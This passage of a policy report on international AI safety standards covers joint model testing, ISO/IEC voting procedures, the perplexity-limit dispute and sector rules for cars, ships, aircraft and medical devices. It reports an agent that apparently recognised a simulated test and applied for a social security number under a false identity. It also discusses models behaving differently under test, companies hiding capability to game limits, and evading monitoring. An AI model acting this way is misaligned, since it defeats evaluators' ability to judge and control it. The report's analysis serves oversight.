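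Translation also caused problems. In Japan's own tests, attacks designed to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so an English test would have badly understated the risk to Japanese users. The law can also differ between countries. One prompt was meant to test whether models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's markers pointed out that the copyright had already expired there.

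Agents were harder to assess. In Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *International Joint Testing Exercise*, one agent handled an average of about 46% of its tasks safely and the other about 23%. The two AI judges' verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The institutes ran only 156 tasks in each language, once each, so a measured pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, even if the tasks are independent.

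A single test run can be misleading. In the hacking part of the same exercise, testers gave the agents ten attempts at each puzzle. On one benchmark of 79 puzzles, one model solved 39 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that five is a reasonable minimum for similar tests. Changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect, while the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. A clause worded only as "test for hacking ability" would leave the choice of benchmark to the tester.

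### The draft standard on testing generative AI

ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed, covers benchmarking and red teaming. It aims to make test results reproducible and comparable, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from IMDA and EnterpriseSG, the two Singaporean agencies behind the proposal. SC 42 discussed the proposal in April. It cites the institutes' first two joint exercises as examples of how to combine testing methods.

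The draft will contain definitions, requirements and guidance, including methods for interpreting and documenting results. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence* page describes it as a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that will not set technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. Two laboratories could therefore both follow it, one using 50 prompts and the other 5,000. The draft's red teaming covers only attacks through prompts, not others such as tampering with the training data.

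Leaving the numbers out makes sense for a horizontal standard, and a figure agreed in 2026 might be out of date by the time of publication. However, someone has to set the numbers if results are to be comparable. A medical committee could refer to ISO/IEC 42119-8 for the method and add its own threshold, sample size and rules for scoring. The committee may have to wait, because the draft builds on two documents that ISO still listed as unfinished in June 2026, one on red teaming and one on evaluating language systems.

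### Tests that stop working

A good test can lose its value while the standard that refers to it stays in force. One cause is saturation, when nearly every new model scores close to the maximum. This has happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. According to the website Understanding AI, the best scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4, and then to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A rule with a threshold based on MMLU could no longer distinguish between leading models.

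Leakage is harder to detect. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, and a model may then remember an answer that it could not have worked out. The institutes published the datasets from their multilingual exercise so that others could repeat the work, but publication also makes the datasets less reliable for testing future models. One solution is to put the rules for writing questions in the standard, along with some examples, while an approved laboratory keeps the actual questions secret and replaces them regularly.

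Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues noted at least seven cases in English where an agent appeared to recognise that its surroundings were simulated. One agent created a false identity and applied for a US social security number, while remarking that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. If it would have refused in a real office, the test made it look more dangerous than it is. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is, which is worse for the public. Realistic tools help, but several of the simulated tools in this exercise were unconvincing. A standard can also require testers to search the logs for signs of recognition, report how often they occur and compare test behaviour with records from ordinary use.

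### Perplexity as a yardstick

A dispute in late 2026 shows how hard it is to choose a measure that companies can't game. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of how capable models are. He wanted developers to use it in safety standards, including agreed limits on capability (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction,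 so a capability limit would forbid developers to go below a certain value.

The measure needs no human markers or AI judges, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But comparisons between companies need care. A post on the forum LessWrong points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, and the second model looks more capable. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The companies would also need to use the same test text, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity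 as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests a third party could easily provide.

A more serious objection is that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 listed the scores behind this argument in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, so a limit on loss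 would have stopped the weaker model first.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' private models behave the same way, which is uncertain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

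Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could game the measure. In most safety tests a company wants a good score, but under a capability limit it wants a bad one, which is much easier to produce. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. Even then, auditors may not be able to tell whether an unusual training method is cheating or just a new idea.

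The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

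These additions would make the yardstick more complete, but they would bring back the problems of ordinary tests, including saturation and models that recognise when someone is testing them. Pachocki had also proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, so the two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. One way to combine the measures would be to apply the limit as soon as a model crosses the threshold on any one of them. A company would then have to disguise its progress on all of them, and a model like o3 could not avoid the limit on the basis of its loss alone. This would also cause more false alarms, since a flaw in any single measure could halt a model that posed no unusual danger.

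## Getting a standard agreed in ISO and IEC

A draft becomes an international standard only if enough countries vote for it. ISO and IEC hold these votes under a joint rulebook, the Directives. The 2026 edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) gives both organisations the same procedures for the first time. It came into force on 5 October, according to an ISO circular (ISO, 2026).

### From proposal to publication

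Companies and individuals cannot propose a standard themselves. They have to persuade a body that can, such as a national standards body, another committee or one of the larger liaison organisations. The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft, or at least an outline. The participating members then make most of the decisions. These are the national bodies that have committed to taking part in the committee and voting.

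| Stage | Document | Who has to agree | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote; in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those in favour must also name experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | The experts in the working group, by consensus | No separate limit |
| Committee | Committee draft | The participating members, by consensus; a two-thirds vote can settle doubtful cases | 8 to 16 weeks for comments on each draft |
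| Enquiry | Enquiry draft, which ISO calls a draft International Standard | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | The same as at enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | No further vote | 6 weeks |

Countries do most of their negotiating over the committee draft. The committee must respond to every comment, and work on the draft continues until the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement, with no important group still opposed on a substantial issue. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto.

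At the enquiry stage every national body may vote, including those outside the committee. A body that would approve the draft only if the committee changed the text must vote no and give technical reasons. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and sends out a final draft, after which nobody may change the technical content.

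The four consultations and ballots take at least 38 weeks at their default lengths. Drafting and answering comments take up most of the remaining time. A project now has 36 months from registration to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to a year. ISO and IEC automatically cancel projects that miss the deadline.

### How a draft with 71% support can fail

Suppose a draft standard on what AI agents may do without permission reaches the enquiry stage. Of the participating members, 27 vote for it and 11 against. Six other national bodies also vote, five for and one against.

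| Votes counted | For | Against | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 27 | 11 | At least two-thirds for | 71% for: met |
| All national bodies | 32 | 12 | At most one-quarter against | 27% against: not met |

The draft fails because 12 of the 44 votes, more than a quarter, are against it. It would have passed if one opponent had voted yes, since 11 of 44 is exactly a quarter. One opponent abstaining would not have been enough, because abstentions are left out of the total and 11 of 43 is 25.6%. Two opponents abstaining would have lowered the share to 10 of 42, or 23.8%. Negative votes without technical comments are also left out of the total.

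The one-quarter limit is usually harder to meet. If all 48 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, 13 of them could block a draft that the other 35 supported. While the text is still a committee draft, a project leader should therefore find out who is likely to object, including countries outside the committee. In the example, the draft would have passed if the one opponent outside the committee had voted yes.

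After a failed vote, the committee can revise the text and hold another eight-week enquiry ballot, return to the committee stage, turn the draft into a technical specification or cancel the project.

### Faster routes

A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing. It skips the enquiry stage, so countries outside the committee do not vote on it. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote can approve it in an eight-week ballot. It may contain requirements, but ISO and IEC can publish competing specifications on the same subject, which makes each less useful as a common reference. TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability, still took about three years, so removing a ballot does not necessarily speed up the drafting.

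A publicly available specification is for urgent needs and requires only a simple majority in its eight-week ballot. After at most six years, the committee must convert it into another kind of document or let it lapse. In February 2026, *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (ISO/IEC/ITU, 2026) listed proposals for two such specifications on AI safety in road vehicles, one for definitions and one for general requirements.

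The third route starts with a document that another organisation has already published. ISO and IEC called it the fast track until October 2026, when the "adoption process" replaced it. A four-week ballot decides whether to begin, again by a two-thirds majority, and the ordinary 12-week enquiry vote follows. The committee gives up the chance to edit the document, so if comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends unless the proposer agreed in advance to put the document through the normal stages.

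### ISO/IEC 42001 and the documents around it

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage AI, is a full International Standard. Proposers of a management system standard like this one must start by submitting a separate justification for it. The standard is dated 2023, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists it among the publications of the year that began in October 2023, so it appeared between October and December 2023.

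In September 2024, after ISO/IEC 42001 had been published, SC 42 was still considering a handbook for small firms, guidance on implementing the standard and guidelines for auditing it. The requirements for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025. Companies could buy certificates for well over a year before there was an agreed international standard for the firms issuing them. A committee planning a certifiable standard should start the auditing documents at the same time as the main text. On the usual five-year cycle, ISO/IEC 42001 would come up for review in 2028.

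### Who is in the room

SC 42 grew from 31 participating members in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page, to 48 in 2025, according to ITU. By 2024 it had more than 800 experts. About 250 people attended each of its main meetings, half of them online.

National bodies appoint the experts in working groups, but the experts act in a personal capacity and can support a text that their own country later votes against. ISO and IEC do not pay them. An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC Directives counted experts' time and travel among the costs of the system, and employers usually pay for both. This favours organisations that can spare a specialist for several weeks a year, which are often large companies.

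Each country has one vote, which limits a company's influence on the ballot. A company probably has more influence during drafting, when a group working by consensus depends on whoever brings a proposed text. A multinational can also offer staff to the national bodies of several countries. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* warns of industry capture, because most national bodies have little AI expertise of their own and rely on domestic stakeholders. The paper bases this argument on how the system works rather than on a count of SC 42's experts by employer, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

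Other interests can still take part through liaison organisations. Those that ISO lists for SC 42 include the European Trade Union Confederation and UNESCO, and they can appoint experts and propose new projects.

The committee's leadership is more concentrated, with an American secretariat and an American chair, Wael Diab, whose term runs to the end of 2027. A chair has no vote and must not represent a country, but judges whether there is consensus. The new Directives encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries, which could affect whom SC 42 chooses to succeed Diab.

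Poorer countries take part less than the membership list suggests. SC 42 reported in 2024 that more than a third of its member countries were developing countries, but attendance at its parent committee, JTC 1, suggests lower participation. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) counts 47 national bodies in the committee's work, while a summary of its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo lists only 25 participating members (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries listed. Zimbabwe and Tanzania had attended the Chengdu meeting six months earlier (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) but were not on the São Paulo list.

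The rules can further reduce such countries' participation. A participating member risks demotion to observer if it misses two committee meetings in a row and has no expert in the technical work, or if it fails to vote on a formal ballot. Once demoted, it must wait a year to return. A small national body can protect its place by casting an abstention, but this does not improve the standard.

ISO and IEC have tried several remedies. Hosts must not charge for meetings and should offer remote access where they can. Organisers of online meetings should avoid the hours between midnight and 5 a.m. in participants' time zones. ISO also runs twinning arrangements, which pair an experienced national body with a less experienced one. In 2026 the twinning policy moved from the Directives to separate guidance.

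On 2 December 2025 ISO, IEC and ITU issued the Seoul Statement at a summit that expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries. According to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), the three organisations promised to take account of how AI interacts with society, to deepen their understanding of how standards affect human rights, to build a more inclusive community and to work with companies and governments on training. These aims are reasonable, but the announcement set no budget, deadline or participation target for them. Remote access saves the price of a flight, but an engineer in Dar es Salaam still needs days to read a draft and prepare comments. Paying for that time would probably help more than another declaration.

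### Bringing in the AI safety institutes

The government institutes that test advanced models have much of the expertise that national standards bodies lack, yet none appears on SC 42's list of liaisons. The 2024 paper that warned of industry capture compares three ways to involve the institutes, using ratings based on the author's judgement.

| Who would set the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
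|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work internally |

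A small group of allied institutes could act quickly and revise its documents often. But most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff, and China might reject rules it did not help write. An agreement between the United States and China would cover the two leading AI powers and might build some trust between them. But it would leave out most of the world, and both governments would have to want it. Neither government signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, so this model looks the furthest from happening.

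Working through SC 42 needs the least political effort. An institute can advise its national body or ask it to appoint one of the institute's specialists to a working group. The convenor can also invite a specialist as a guest for up to two meetings. However, the institute must work at the committee's speed.

The paper treats the models as compatible, and the first and third fit together well. Institutes could develop a test and try it on real models, and SC 42 could then give it wider standing. ISO/IEC 42119-8, Singapore's proposal on testing generative AI, is already following a similar course, since it draws on the institutes' joint exercises. The adoption process is shorter. If the institutes published a finished protocol and agreed to its submission, any participating member of SC 42 could propose it, and the two ballots would take 16 weeks. However, the protocol would have to satisfy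 countries that had no chance to edit it, so the institutes should consult widely before they publish.

### How far behind the process is

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

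If SC 42 had registered a standard for such agents in the month the index appeared, the project would have until October 2028 to reach its final vote under today's rules, or October 2029 with the extension. The first edition could then go up to five years before a review. Requirements that experts began writing when agents failed 39 of 40 projects might therefore still be in force in 2034.

The new rules could lengthen the time between later reviews. From May 2027 the committee will set a "stability date" for each document, by which it must review the text. The limit is five years for a first edition but 12 years after each confirmation. A committee may start a revision at any time, but someone has to notice that the standard is outdated and find experts to revise it.

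SC 42 has struggled even to agree on definitions. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a 36-month timetable for amending its vocabulary standard to cover generative AI, with consultation on the committee draft scheduled for October 2025 and publication for October 2026.

Some requirements become outdated faster than others. The index measures how capable agents are, not how dangerous, and a rule that an operator must be able to stop an agent makes sense at either score. A rule that a person must check every result is more likely to become outdated, because it is easy to follow when agents rarely finish anything useful but hard when they complete thousands of tasks a day. Thresholds and test methods are likely to become outdated fastest.

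### Ways to speed it up

The 36-month limit should discourage delays, but it does not cover preliminary work. A committee can study an idea for two years before it makes a formal proposal. With the proposal ballot and the extension, a standard could still take more than six years to reach its final vote. A committee close to its deadline may also drop a difficult clause so that the rest of the standard can proceed. Time that laboratories spend comparing results on the same test does not count towards the limit, which helps with testable requirements.

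A more promising change is to separate the parts of a standard that date quickly from those that don't. The main text could contain the definitions and duties, while a companion document listed the current tests and thresholds. An ordinary annex wouldn't solve the problem, because changing it requires an amendment with its own ballots. "Standards as databases", which the Directives allow, are a better tool because members can change entries one at a time. By default, a change takes about six months from request to publication, including eight weeks for comments and a six-week vote with the same two approval thresholds as a final draft.

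For a frontier model standard, the database could list approved tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and members could withdraw a test once models had learned its answers. Setting up the database would still require the full procedure and the approval of the technical management board, which oversees the committees. Frequent votes would be hardest on small national bodies, which already struggle to keep up. A certificate would need to state which version of the database the auditor had used.

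Questions about a standard's existing wording can now get a quicker answer. A certification body or national body can ask for a clarification, and the responsible group has four weeks to reply once it accepts the request. If two auditors disagreed about whether "user" includes another AI agent, the group could explain what the text means but could not add a requirement for agents.

AI could shorten drafting by grouping similar comments, checking terms against the vocabulary standard and suggesting wording, within the limits of ISO and IEC's guidance on using AI in committee work. ISO and IEC issued a second version of that guidance in June 2026. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) explains that the guidance distinguishes tools that individuals choose from those licensed by national members or by ISO and IEC. The guidance also covers confidentiality and intellectual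 property, which matter because an expert might paste an unpublished draft into a public chatbot.

However, AI doesn't shorten the ballots or settle a disagreement between two governments. If AI halved the time spent on all the other work, a project that would otherwise take three years to reach its final vote would still take about 20 months. AI could also add work, because a company can use the same tools to produce hundreds of plausible objections to a draft, and the committee has to respond to every one that the company's national body passes on.

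## Setting rules for cars, ships, aircraft and medical devices

AI safety rules can also come from the specialised international bodies through which governments already agree on rules for cars, ships, aircraft and medical devices. These bodies have begun to deal with AI, and the work on cars is the furthest along. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. The United States and China both voted for them, although neither signed the Paris Declaration later that year.

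### One set of rules under two treaties

Officials from several dozen countries meet at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, to agree on technical rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The forum's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, prepared the new rules. Industry associations, researchers and campaigners can attend GRVA's meetings and submit papers, but only governments can vote.

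WP.29 works under two treaties because countries let cars onto the market in two different ways. Under the EU's system, known as type approval, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can act later if it finds a defect.

The 1958 Agreement suits type approval. A manufacturer gets approval from the authority of one member country, and the other countries that apply the same regulation must accept it. A carmaker with German approval can therefore sell the same model in Japan without repeating the tests.

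The 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, does not provide for mutual recognition. Its members agree on "global technical regulations", which serve as templates for national law. Each member should then start its own process for adopting the rules, and a member that decides it can't adopt them must explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator. Sidley's lawyers think the United States "almost certainly will not" write the proposed regulation into its own regulations.

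On 24 June 2026, governments voted on the same requirements under both agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part and approved them unanimously, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add them to the 1998 Agreement.

A standard for frontier models could copy this arrangement. Countries that approved models before release would accept each other's approvals, and the rest would use the same text as a template for their own rules. Developers could then use much of the same evidence in both groups of countries, even if the United States and China never accepted foreign approvals.

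### When the rules take effect

Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the version under the 1998 Agreement, has existed since the vote, but no manufacturer has to follow it until a country puts it into law. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry is already preparing mandatory national standards that build on the global text, with more detailed technical requirements and new rules on training users.

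The version under the 1958 Agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The agreement gives countries six months to object, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) sent the formal notification on 30 July, so the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the agreement's 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. A country can also accept the regulation but announce that it will not apply it from that date.

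Manufacturers will probably be able to apply before the official guidance is ready. GRVA sent a guidance document to WP.29 for possible adoption in March 2027, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Some countries wanted to finish it sooner, but others worried that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

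Even after a car is approved, national traffic law determines where it may drive itself. At WP.29's March meeting, the carmakers' international association asked for more harmonisation of the rules on using automated driving, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules apply to systems that perform the whole task of driving under stated conditions. They cover cars that need a person to take over in some situations, but not driver aids such as adaptive cruise control. The manufacturer has to define the conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, such as road types, weather, lighting and geographic limits. It can limit its claims to, for example, motorways in daylight.

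| Part of the rules | What the manufacturer does | What the authority can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Runs processes for managing risk from development until after sale, including oversight of suppliers | Audits the processes |
| Testing | Combines simulation, track tests and driving on public roads | Whether the simulations are credible; it may run confirmatory tests |
| Safety case | Sets out why the system poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence | Whether the evidence supports the argument |
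| In-service monitoring | Reports critical events promptly and wider trends periodically | Whether the car performs as the safety case predicted |
| Data recorder | Stores safety-related data in a standard format | What the system did before a crash |

The safety case brings the other parts together in a set of claims, supporting arguments and evidence. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car can respond safely to a child who steps out from between parked vehicles. The argument might be that the car slows down beside parked vehicles so that it can stop within the distance visible to its sensors. The evidence could include thousands of simulated encounters, track tests with a moving dummy that confirm the simulated braking distances, and records showing that the car slows down beside parked vehicles on public roads. If the track tests showed longer braking distances than the simulation,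 the manufacturer would have to correct the simulation before relying on it.

This approach differs from the invented triage clause, which set a 1% limit and a sample size. According to the March minutes, the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Much of the reason is the distance a test would have to cover. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the rule of three used earlier, a test fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need five years, and a major software update could make the earlier miles irrelevant.

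Monitoring cars after sale can supply some of the missing evidence, because a large fleet covers long distances quickly. It can also reveal when an update has changed how a car behaves. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes that monitoring should give an early warning when a car no longer responds like the version that passed its assessment. The drawback is that the public is exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates.

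### How careful is a careful driver?

The general requirement is that the system drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". When NHTSA asked for comments on the draft in January 2026, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American carmakers' group, objected that nobody had defined this driver or explained how to measure equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer advocacy non-profit that tests products, made almost the same complaint.

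The Alliance and Consumer Reports disagreed about what should follow. The Alliance wanted regulators to rely for now on the broader test of "unreasonable risk", and argued that no country had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposed. Consumer Reports wanted independent experts or the regulator to examine each safety case, because otherwise it could amount to a manufacturer's unreviewed claims about its own product. Consumer Reports is more convincing on this point, because a safety case checked only by the manufacturer is weak evidence, and a shortage of qualified assessors is a reason to train more of them.

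The Alliance had a stronger case on some of the definitions. Under the draft, an injury that needed "medical attention" could trigger a report, and buying a bandage at a pharmacy might count as medical attention. A car that needed towing could also trigger one, even if a light knock had only disabled a sensor. With thresholds this broad, regulators may receive so many trivial reports that they miss the serious ones. Consumer Reports also pointed out that an incident total means little unless the company reports how many miles its cars drove.

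GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* may not settle the main dispute. A proposed passage would have manufacturers explain how they interpret the careful driver, without treating any one approach as better. One authority might therefore accept a comparison with average crash rates, while another might insist on the harder comparison with an alert, sober driver.

Under the 1958 Agreement, this difference also affects countries other than the one that makes the decision. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on authorities' competence would also apply to countries that only accept approvals granted elsewhere. Britain's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This spares small countries the cost of assessing every car, but they have to depend on the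 judgement of whichever authority the manufacturer chose.

WP.29 intends to keep revising the rules, with at least two rounds of amendments expected in the next phase, according to a request recorded by GlobalAutoRegs. The definitions are also still under discussion. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how AI affects animals, proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the matter again in July.

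### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is writing a code for ships that computers or people on shore can operate. The code sets goals and leaves room for different technical solutions. One of its principles is that every such ship must have a human master responsible for it, though the master need not be on board.

IMO chose to start with a voluntary code. In June 2025, its Maritime Safety Committee scheduled adoption for May 2026, followed by a period for countries to gain experience with the code. The committee planned to start work on a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

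The voluntary period lets governments find faults in the text before it becomes binding. But it lasts several years, and during those years a country can register an autonomous ship under its own rules, leaving other countries to decide whether to let that ship into their ports. Shipping companies can choose where to register their ships, and differences between national rules could influence that choice.

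### Medical devices

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum includes regulators from the United States, the EU, China, Japan and elsewhere. In January 2025 it published ten guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training data separate from test data and monitor devices after release. They should also assess how well the person and the software perform together. For the hospital triage assistant, this would mean testing both how often it makes mistakes and whether nurses notice them.

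The principles aren't binding, and each regulator still decides which devices to allow. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run a joint programme in which one audit of a manufacturer's quality management can serve all five regulators, but the manufacturer may still need separate approval for the device in each country.

Medical regulators have a useful method for handling software updates, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

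A plan for the triage assistant could allow the software firm to retrain it on new patient records, as long as it still passed the emergency test. A new version of the general-purpose model the assistant is built on would be harder to cover, because the firm doesn't know what its supplier will change.

### Aircraft

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, sets minimum standards for aviation, and national or regional authorities certify aircraft designs. Under existing methods for safety-critical software, engineers trace each part of the code back to a written requirement and show that they have tested it. A neural network doesn't fit this approach because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that come from training, none of which corresponds by itself to a requirement such as "recognise the runway".

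The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a method that gives more weight to the data and the training process. Its 2024 guidance covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. A joint committee of two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has also been writing a process standard for machine learning in aircraft. The committee began with models that stop learning before installation, so that the model used in flight is the one engineers tested.

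This caution limits how companies can use AI in aircraft, but it makes certification manageable. Authorities can examine a fixed model, such as one that recognises runways, but they have no comparable way to certify a system that changes its own behaviour between flights.

### How the four systems compare

The table shows the arrangements for each sector, including older rules that apply to AI along with other technology.

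| | Cars | Ships | Medical devices | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments at WP.29 agree on rules; national authorities approve cars, or manufacturers self-certify | Governments at IMO agree on rules; the country of registration certifies ships | Regulators agree on principles; each one decides on devices | Governments at ICAO set minimum standards; aviation authorities certify designs |
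| Whether the AI text binds | Regulation 185 will bind countries that apply it; the 1998 version needs national law | The first code is voluntary; a mandatory one is planned for 2032 | No | European rules are at the proposal stage |
| How approvals cross borders | Automatic among countries applying the same 1958 regulation | Other countries generally accept ship certificates but can inspect ships in port | Some regulators share audits, but not device approvals | Mostly through agreements between authorities |
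| Software updates | A certified process for managing updates; changes to approved features may need a new decision | The country of registration, or a body acting for it, checks significant changes | Some regulators approve planned changes in advance | The authority must approve major design changes |

A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers how carmakers manage software updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records a proposal that each certificate state which version of the regulation it applies to, because a carmaker's system for managing updates may have to change when the regulation does.

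Working through a sector body can be slow. The group that drafted the driving rules began in 2019, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so it took about seven years to reach a vote. By comparison, ISO now gives its committees three years to reach the approval stage. The advantage of the car route is that approval authorities, test laboratories and legal penalties are already in place when the rules are adopted.

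### What a general-purpose model lacks

Regulators in all four sectors deal with physical products. A country can refuse to register a car or stop a ship in port, and a manufacturer can't deliver 10,000 cars overnight unnoticed. By contrast, a company can offer a general-purpose AI model over the internet from another country, and anyone can copy the model once its weights are public. Governments can still put pressure on the company or its data centres, but the model doesn't normally pass an inspector at a border.

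These sectors also required licences before they began using AI. An authority that doubts an automated car is safe can refuse it the same approval it would refuse a car with bad brakes. For a general-purpose model, most countries would first have to create the licence, decide which models need one and give some agency the staff to assess them. Those steps require legislation, which a technical committee can't pass.

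It is harder to overcome the difference in how well the harms are known. Regulators have decades of records on road deaths and know roughly what a good driver does. They know in advance that they are trying to prevent crashes, even if they can't predict every cause. A general-purpose model might give bad medical advice, help with a cyberattack or delete a company's files, and no single record or competent person provides a benchmark for all of these. The model also has no operational design domain, because people can use it for almost any subject.

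Some parts of the car rules would still work. A developer could write a safety case for one deployment, such as an agent that pays invoices, with limits on the accounts it can reach and the sums it can send. Auditors could examine the developer's safety management without a physical product to inspect. The car rules also require manufacturers to manage safety throughout their supply chains, which addresses the gap in the triage example. But the Alliance warned that even carmakers often can't see far into their suppliers' work.

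In-service reporting may be the easiest part to borrow. A developer could report serious incidents promptly and publish broader trends at intervals. It would also need a measure of use, equivalent to miles driven, because ten harmful actions in a thousand tasks is a far higher rate than ten in a billion. For the agent that pays invoices, this could be the number of payments. For a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to chemistry, the developer would have to count conversations by type of use, which would require agreement on the types.

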